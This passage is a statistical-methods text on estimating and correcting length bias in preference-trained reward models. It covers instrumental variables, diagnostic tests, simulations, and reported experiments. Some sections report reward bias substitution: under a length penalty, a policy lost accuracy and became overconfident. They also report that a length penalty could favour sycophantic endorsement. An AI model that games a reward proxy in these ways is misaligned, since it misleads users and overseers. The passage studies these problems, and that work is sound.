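*Mendelian Randomization Methods for Causal Inference* (2025) gives a general version for several instruments, which divides their combined strength by their number. It also repeats a 1997 rule of thumb that an F below 10 indicates weak instruments.

The weak version of the first worked example is x = 0.1z + u, where z and u have variance 1. Its first-stage F averages about 2 with 100 observations and 11 with 1,000. With 100 observations, the standard error of the first-stage coefficient is as large as the coefficient. In about 16% of samples of this size, the estimated coefficient is negative, so the instrumental ratio divides by a number with the wrong sign.

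Several weak instruments together cause a more systematic error. Two-stage least squares then keeps roughly 1/F of the least-squares bias, so an F of 4 leaves about a quarter of it. *Weak Instrumental Variables* (2021) adds that the usual confidence intervals are unreliable when F is below the threshold of 10.

*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) recommends the Anderson–Rubin method for weak instruments. It takes a trial value b for the effect, computes y − bx, and tests whether the result is correlated with the instrument. The confidence interval contains every b that passes. In the worked example

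y − bx = (1 − b)x + 2u + e,

which is uncorrelated with z only at the true value, b = 1. If the instrument does not move x at all, every b passes and the interval is infinite, which correctly shows that the data contain no information about the effect. The structural mean model described earlier applies the same idea to choices.

Preference pairs from the same user or prompt resemble each other, which can make the ordinary F-statistic too large. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* suggests an "effective F" for data with uneven or correlated errors.

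A very large number of instruments can make F misleadingly low. If 4,096 random instructions explained 30% of the variation in length across 40,000 pairs, F would be about 5. *The First-stage F Test with Many Weak Instruments* (2023) notes that the test assumes a fixed number of instruments, and that with many instruments, a low F does not necessarily mean they are weak. Two-stage least squares would still leave about a fifth of the bias in this example, so the developer would need an estimator designed for many instruments.

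When several features are endogenous, their effects cannot be separated if the instructions all change the features in the same proportions, even if every feature has an F-statistic in the hundreds.

### Testing the control-function residual

After collecting the labels, the developer can test whether the coefficient λ on the first-stage residual is zero. *Plausibly Exogenous Instruments in Probit Models* (2026) notes that this coefficient both tests and corrects for endogeneity. In a linear model, λ is the slope from the variation in length that the instrument does not explain, minus the slope from the variation that it does explain. If the two slopes are equal, λ is zero and the correction does not change the estimate.

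A nonzero λ has several possible explanations. Suppose that nothing unobserved affects both length and the rating, but the instruction itself makes answers clearer:

x = z + u
y = x + 0.5z + e.

Suppose the true slope is 1, least squares gives 1.25, and the instrumental-variable estimate is 1.5. Regressing y on x and the first-stage residual then gives a residual coefficient of λ = −0.5. With enough data, the test indicates strong endogeneity, but the correction doubles the error. The two slopes can also differ because the instrumental-variable estimate gives more weight to certain raters, or because the effect of length is nonlinear and the instrument mostly changes the length of short answers.

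*Optimal Linear Instrumental Variables Approximations* (2018) warns that the classical test, which compares the least squares and instrumental variable estimates, is uninformative when the linear model is wrong. It proposes a version that tolerates this misspecification and is also run as a t-test on a first-stage residual. This version still assumes that the instrument is valid.

A λ close to zero is reassuring only if the test could have detected a worrying value. A pilot with a few hundred labels may miss substantial endogeneity, so the developer should report the confidence interval for λ.

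### Over-identification tests

One instrument for one feature gives a single estimate with nothing to compare it to. With two or more instruments, each should give the same estimate if all are valid and the effect is the same for everyone. In a linear model, the Sargan test takes the residuals from two-stage least squares, regresses them on all the instruments, and multiplies the R² of that regression by the sample size. A large value means the instruments give different estimates. When the outcome is a choice, a simple alternative is to fit the control function separately with each instrument and compare the slopes.

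The test cannot detect instruments that are all wrong in the same way. In the earlier example, raters valued a unit of length at 0.2 and a unit of accuracy at 0.4, and "be brief" removed half a unit of accuracy along with each unit of length, so it gives an apparent length effect of 0.4. If "answer in one paragraph" changes the two features in the same proportions, it also gives 0.4, and the test passes even though both estimates are twice the true value. "Check every fact" raises accuracy by one unit and length by half a unit, which gives an apparent length effect of 1.0. This disagrees with the other estimates, so the test fails. The test is more useful when the instruments work in very different ways, though a failure does not show which of them is invalid.

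Valid instruments can fail the test too. An instruction that produced wider gaps for specialists gave an average taste for length of 0.083, while one that produced equal gaps for everyone would give 0.05. With enough labels, the test would reject this pair, even though each instruction gives a correct average for its own mix of raters.

### Placebo outcomes

A placebo outcome is something the instrument should not affect. One kind is a trait fixed before the instruction went out, such as the age of the user's account. Random assignment makes this trait unrelated to the instruction among all users, so if it differs between instruction groups among the users who left labels, the instruction influenced who responded.

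In the earlier example, engaged users supplied 83% of reactions to terse answers and 95% of reactions to detailed ones. If the service could identify engaged users from their past activity, 200 reactions to each kind of answer would be enough to detect this difference, which would be almost four times its standard error.

Another kind of check tests exclusion. For some prompts, such as a request for a single date, the instruction "be brief" barely changes the length of the answer. If raters still prefer one version on these prompts, the instruction is affecting their preferences through something other than length. The developer should choose the prompts in advance, because selecting pairs that happened to come out equally long can introduce a new correlation.

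Experts can also check whether the instruction changed the accuracy or completeness of the answers. The loss of critical items in *Remembered as Brief* amounts to a failed test of this kind.

### What no test can establish

A failed placebo test can refute exclusion, but passing one only rules out the routes the developer thought to check. Wu and colleagues describe exclusion as untestable. Independence has a similar limit, because no test can compare the instruction with factors nobody recorded. The random draw and the collection of labels from nearly everyone support it instead. Tests also cannot show whether the estimate applies to raters whose answers the instruction did not change, or whether length should count in the reward.

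A developer can still ask how much a violation would matter. *Plausibly Exogenous Instruments in Probit Models* adds a direct effect of the instrument, γz, to the choice model and considers the result at a given γ. For a simple linear version, suppose that an instruction shortens answers by 120 words and lowers their win rate by 12 percentage points. If exclusion holds, length is worth 10 points per 100 words. If the instruction could also have changed the win rate directly by up to 6 points in either direction, the effect of length lies between

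(12 − 6)/1.2 = 5 and (12 + 6)/1.2 = 15

points per 100 words. The choice of 6 points is a judgement, but readers can see it and substitute their own.

### Why held-out labels are a poor test

Developers usually judge a reward model by how well it predicts labels kept out of training. If those labels come from the same source as the training labels, they contain the same confounding, and a correct model can score worse than a biased one.

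In the earlier example, 40% of all users would choose a technical answer over a plain one, but experts wrote most of the prompts, so 60% of the labels favoured the technical answer. An ordinary reward model learns to score the technical answer higher and predicts 60% of held-out choices correctly. A perfectly corrected model scores the plain answer higher and predicts only 40% correctly. A developer who selected models by held-out accuracy would therefore discard the corrected model, even though it ranks the two answers as most users would.

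A correction can also leave accuracy unchanged. For the specialists and laypeople, the fitted slope on length was 0.47 and the correct slope was 0.20. Both slopes are positive, so both models always pick the longer answer and have the same accuracy on any set of labels.

### A randomised holdout

A better test set uses choices from raters whom the developer assigned to pairs at random. It can be small, and it should be kept out of training. In the example of technical answers, the corrected model would predict 60% of these choices correctly, compared with 40% for the ordinary model.

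Only the pairs on which the two models disagree affect the comparison of accuracy, so the developer can label only those pairs. Selecting them uses the responses but no information about the raters, so it does not bring the confounding back. If the better model is right on 60% of the disagreements, about 200 labels give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the models disagree on a tenth of all pairs, a random sample would need about 2,000 labels to give the same chance.

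The developer should also compare the predicted share of raters choosing an answer with the actual share, which reveals errors that accuracy misses. When one answer was two units longer, the ordinary model predicted that 72% of raters would choose it, but 60% of the whole population would. With 1,000 randomised labels on such pairs, the observed share has a standard error of only about 1.5 percentage points.

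A randomised holdout still contains any rater error, so checking for that requires labels from experts who have verified the answers.

### Simulated labels with a known reward

Nobody knows the true reward behind real labels. In a semi-synthetic dataset, the prompts and responses are real but the developer simulates the raters. The developer therefore knows the true reward, and the responses still contain the real side effects of the instructions used to generate them. A developer could use such a dataset to test a random word target as an instrument for length.

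1. Take 20,000 prompts and give each to a simulated user with a hidden taste for detail, v, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1.
2. Have a language model write answer A with a word target that rises with v and with a random number z, also of variance 1. Have it write answer B with a standard target. Measure the actual lengths.
3. Set the true reward. In version one, it is 0.5 per unit of length. In version two, raters also value coverage, the share of key points that an answer includes, at 0.5 per unit.
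4. Let each user pick A if its advantage in reward plus a normal noise term is positive. Give the noise variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with v.
5. Fit an ordinary probit model and a control function to the choices, using only the length gap and, for the control function, its residual. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with 100 fresh draws of the noise.

If the language model stays close to its word targets, version one reproduces the chat service from the section on estimation. The true share of users who would choose an answer one unit longer is 69%, but the ordinary probit predicts 81%. With 20,000 labels, the control function's prediction has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so a single run is enough to distinguish 69% from 81%.

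The developer should fix the criteria before looking at the results:

| Check | Counts for the instrument | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Version one: average prediction for an answer one unit longer | Within 1 point of 69% | More than 3 points away |
| Version one: 95% intervals that contain the truth | At least 90 of 100 | Fewer than 90 |
| Noise made independent of v: runs where λ is significant at the 5% level | At most 10 of 100 | More than 10 |
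| Version two: average prediction when only length changes | Still within 1 point of 69% | More than 3 points away |

Results between these limits would call for more prompts or a closer look at the word targets. The test in the last row is the hardest to pass. If each extra unit of length brings 0.4 units of coverage, the estimated slope moves from 0.5 towards 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, and the predicted share moves towards 76%. The instrument would then fail to isolate the effect of length, even though its F-statistic could be very high.

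The developer should compare differences in known and estimated reward between answers to the same prompt, because *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes clear that comparisons identify only these differences. A more serious limitation is that simulated users' preferences depend only on the features the designer included. Failure in the simulation is therefore strong evidence against the instrument, but success doesn't show whether real raters notice something else that the word target changes.

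### Reward bias substitution

All these tests use a fixed set of responses, but the trained policy will write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues call the evaluation responses the audit distribution and the trained policy's responses the policy-induced distribution. They study corrections that reduce a reward model's reliance on one feature, such as length. The simplest version estimates how much each unit of length adds to the score in the audit data, then subtracts that amount for each unit. This guarantees that a check on the same data will find no remaining reliance on length.

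The policy may also have changed in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcome by whether the true reward rose or fell and whether the policy's average on some other irrelevant feature moved. They prove that no benchmark computed from the audit data can reliably tell these outcomes apart, even if it includes the true reward of every audited response.

The proof uses three features, here called length, confidence and accuracy. The true reward is accuracy alone, the reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes length. The features are independent in the audit data, which stay the same throughout. Only the starting model changes, which changes the correlations between features in the answers it writes. When the features are normally distributed, removing length changes the policy's average confidence and average accuracy by −ρ/β each, where ρ is that feature's correlation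 with length. The table uses β = 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The benchmark scores are the same in all four rows, but the correction helps in two and hurts in the other two. "Substitution" is a loose name for the third row, because confidence falls there, but the definition counts a change in another irrelevant feature in either direction.

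The theorem assumes that the audit responses don't come from the starting model. If they do and β is known, the developer can reweight them to estimate what the policy will do, but the estimate is unreliable when the policy favours responses that the starting model rarely produces. A companion theorem shows that the developer can classify the outcome by measuring the true reward and the other features under the policies trained with and without the correction. Those measurements define the outcomes, so the theorem is mainly useful as a list of what to report.

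#### What published methods report

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found too little reported evidence to establish that any of them succeeded. With five methods, the true reward, usually approximated by win rates, fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-evaluation. For another twelve, the studies reported better policies but did not measure all the other features that might have changed. These twelve include the counterfactual pairs of Kim and colleagues and the data augmentation of Liu and colleagues, both described in the previous section. For the remaining 13, the studies either did not measure the correction's effect on the true reward or did not isolate it.

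The re-evaluation tested two methods on five reward models, each of which picked the best of 64 answers to every prompt. One method fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. On general instructions, this cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, which a policy chooses between, it rose from 0.103 to 0.116. On mathematics problems, the same-prompt correlation rose from 0.076 to 0.096, and with one reward model the share of correct answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

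The other method removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activity. It brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five models on general instructions. The corrected model's choices beat the uncorrected model's in 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons for four models, but in only 46.2% for the fifth. A developer who tested only one reward model could have concluded that each method helped or that it didn't, depending on the model.

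Audit scores still have some value. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models. Accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results when the reward model picked the best of several answers, and 0.61 with results after reinforcement learning.

### The length-penalty experiment

To see substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens in an answer and trained four policies at each setting, for 600 steps each.

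| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-question accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

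Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The AUROC is the probability that the policy states more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Training without a penalty left both measures almost unchanged, which suggests that the penalty caused the damage. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the penalty worked.

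The harm at 8 points is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval for open-question accuracy of 29% to 52%. At 4 points, most changes are near or below the threshold of significance. Most of the overconfidence comes from the fall in accuracy, since stated confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy fell by 15 points.

Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. Other research has found that reward models favour confident answers and penalise hedging, and a length penalty discourages hedging. But Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the policy relied more on the reward for confidence, or whether it refused more questions. The experiment shows that the penalty did harm that a narrow check would miss, but gives weaker evidence about why. It covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of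 training prompts.

They also measured whether the policy dropped correct answers when a user pushed back, a form of sycophancy, and found no significant change. But length and sycophancy were correlated in a separate set of 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement in some settings.

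An instrumental correction would need the same policy-level checks, because it also changes the weight on only one feature. Lamparth and colleagues recommend training or selecting with the corrected reward from at least two starting models, and reporting length, confidence and sycophancy alongside a measure of the true reward. If the true reward falls, the developer should try subtracting only part of the estimated length effect. If a partial correction improves the true reward, the full correction went too far. If no partial correction helps, length was probably carrying information about quality.

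### Causal identification and randomised instruments

An appendix by Lamparth and colleagues explains why they do not try to solve the problem by identifying which features truly cause the reward. A feature is causally spurious if it has no direct effect on the true reward, so that any influence passes through other features. What an analyst can observe is whether the average reward varies with the feature once the others are held fixed. The two definitions agree only under three conditions:

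- The responses must be varied enough for each feature to change while the others stay the same.
- Independence in the data must reflect a real absence of effects, as opposed to several effects that happen to cancel (statisticians call this faithfulness).
- No unobserved factor may affect both the features and the reward.

Preference data alone cannot establish these conditions. Comparisons identify rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, and the same labels fit several causal explanations. Long answers may win because raters like length, because they like the thoroughness that comes with it, or because people who like long answers ask questions that produce them. The last condition concerns variables missing from the dataset, so no analysis of the dataset can confirm it.

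The first condition can also fail for features that count things in the text, because these cannot always vary freely. A five-word answer, for example, has no room for ten exclamation marks. Length raises a further problem because it can have a direct effect, by making an answer more comprehensive, and indirect effects through features such as hedging.

This objection only partly applies to randomised instruments. According to the appendix, interventions could identify a feature's direct effect, and a random instruction is an intervention. It adds information that ordinary preference data lack, and randomisation makes it independent of unobserved rater factors. The developer no longer has to assume that the third condition holds for the original responses.

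The instruction still changes several features at once, but measuring the direct effect of one feature requires holding the others fixed. The developer therefore needs either the exclusion restriction or more instructions. An instrument also recovers effects on raters' choices, which may not match the "true reward" in the appendix.

The impossibility result also applies to instruments. If a developer could identify the effect of every feature, and those effects stayed the same for new responses, the reward would be correct for any response the policy produced. An instrument for length alone corrects one weight and leaves any errors in the others, so whether the policy improves still depends on the starting model. To check, the developer can randomise the instruction again on the new policy's responses, collect fresh labels, and see whether the estimated effect of length has changed.
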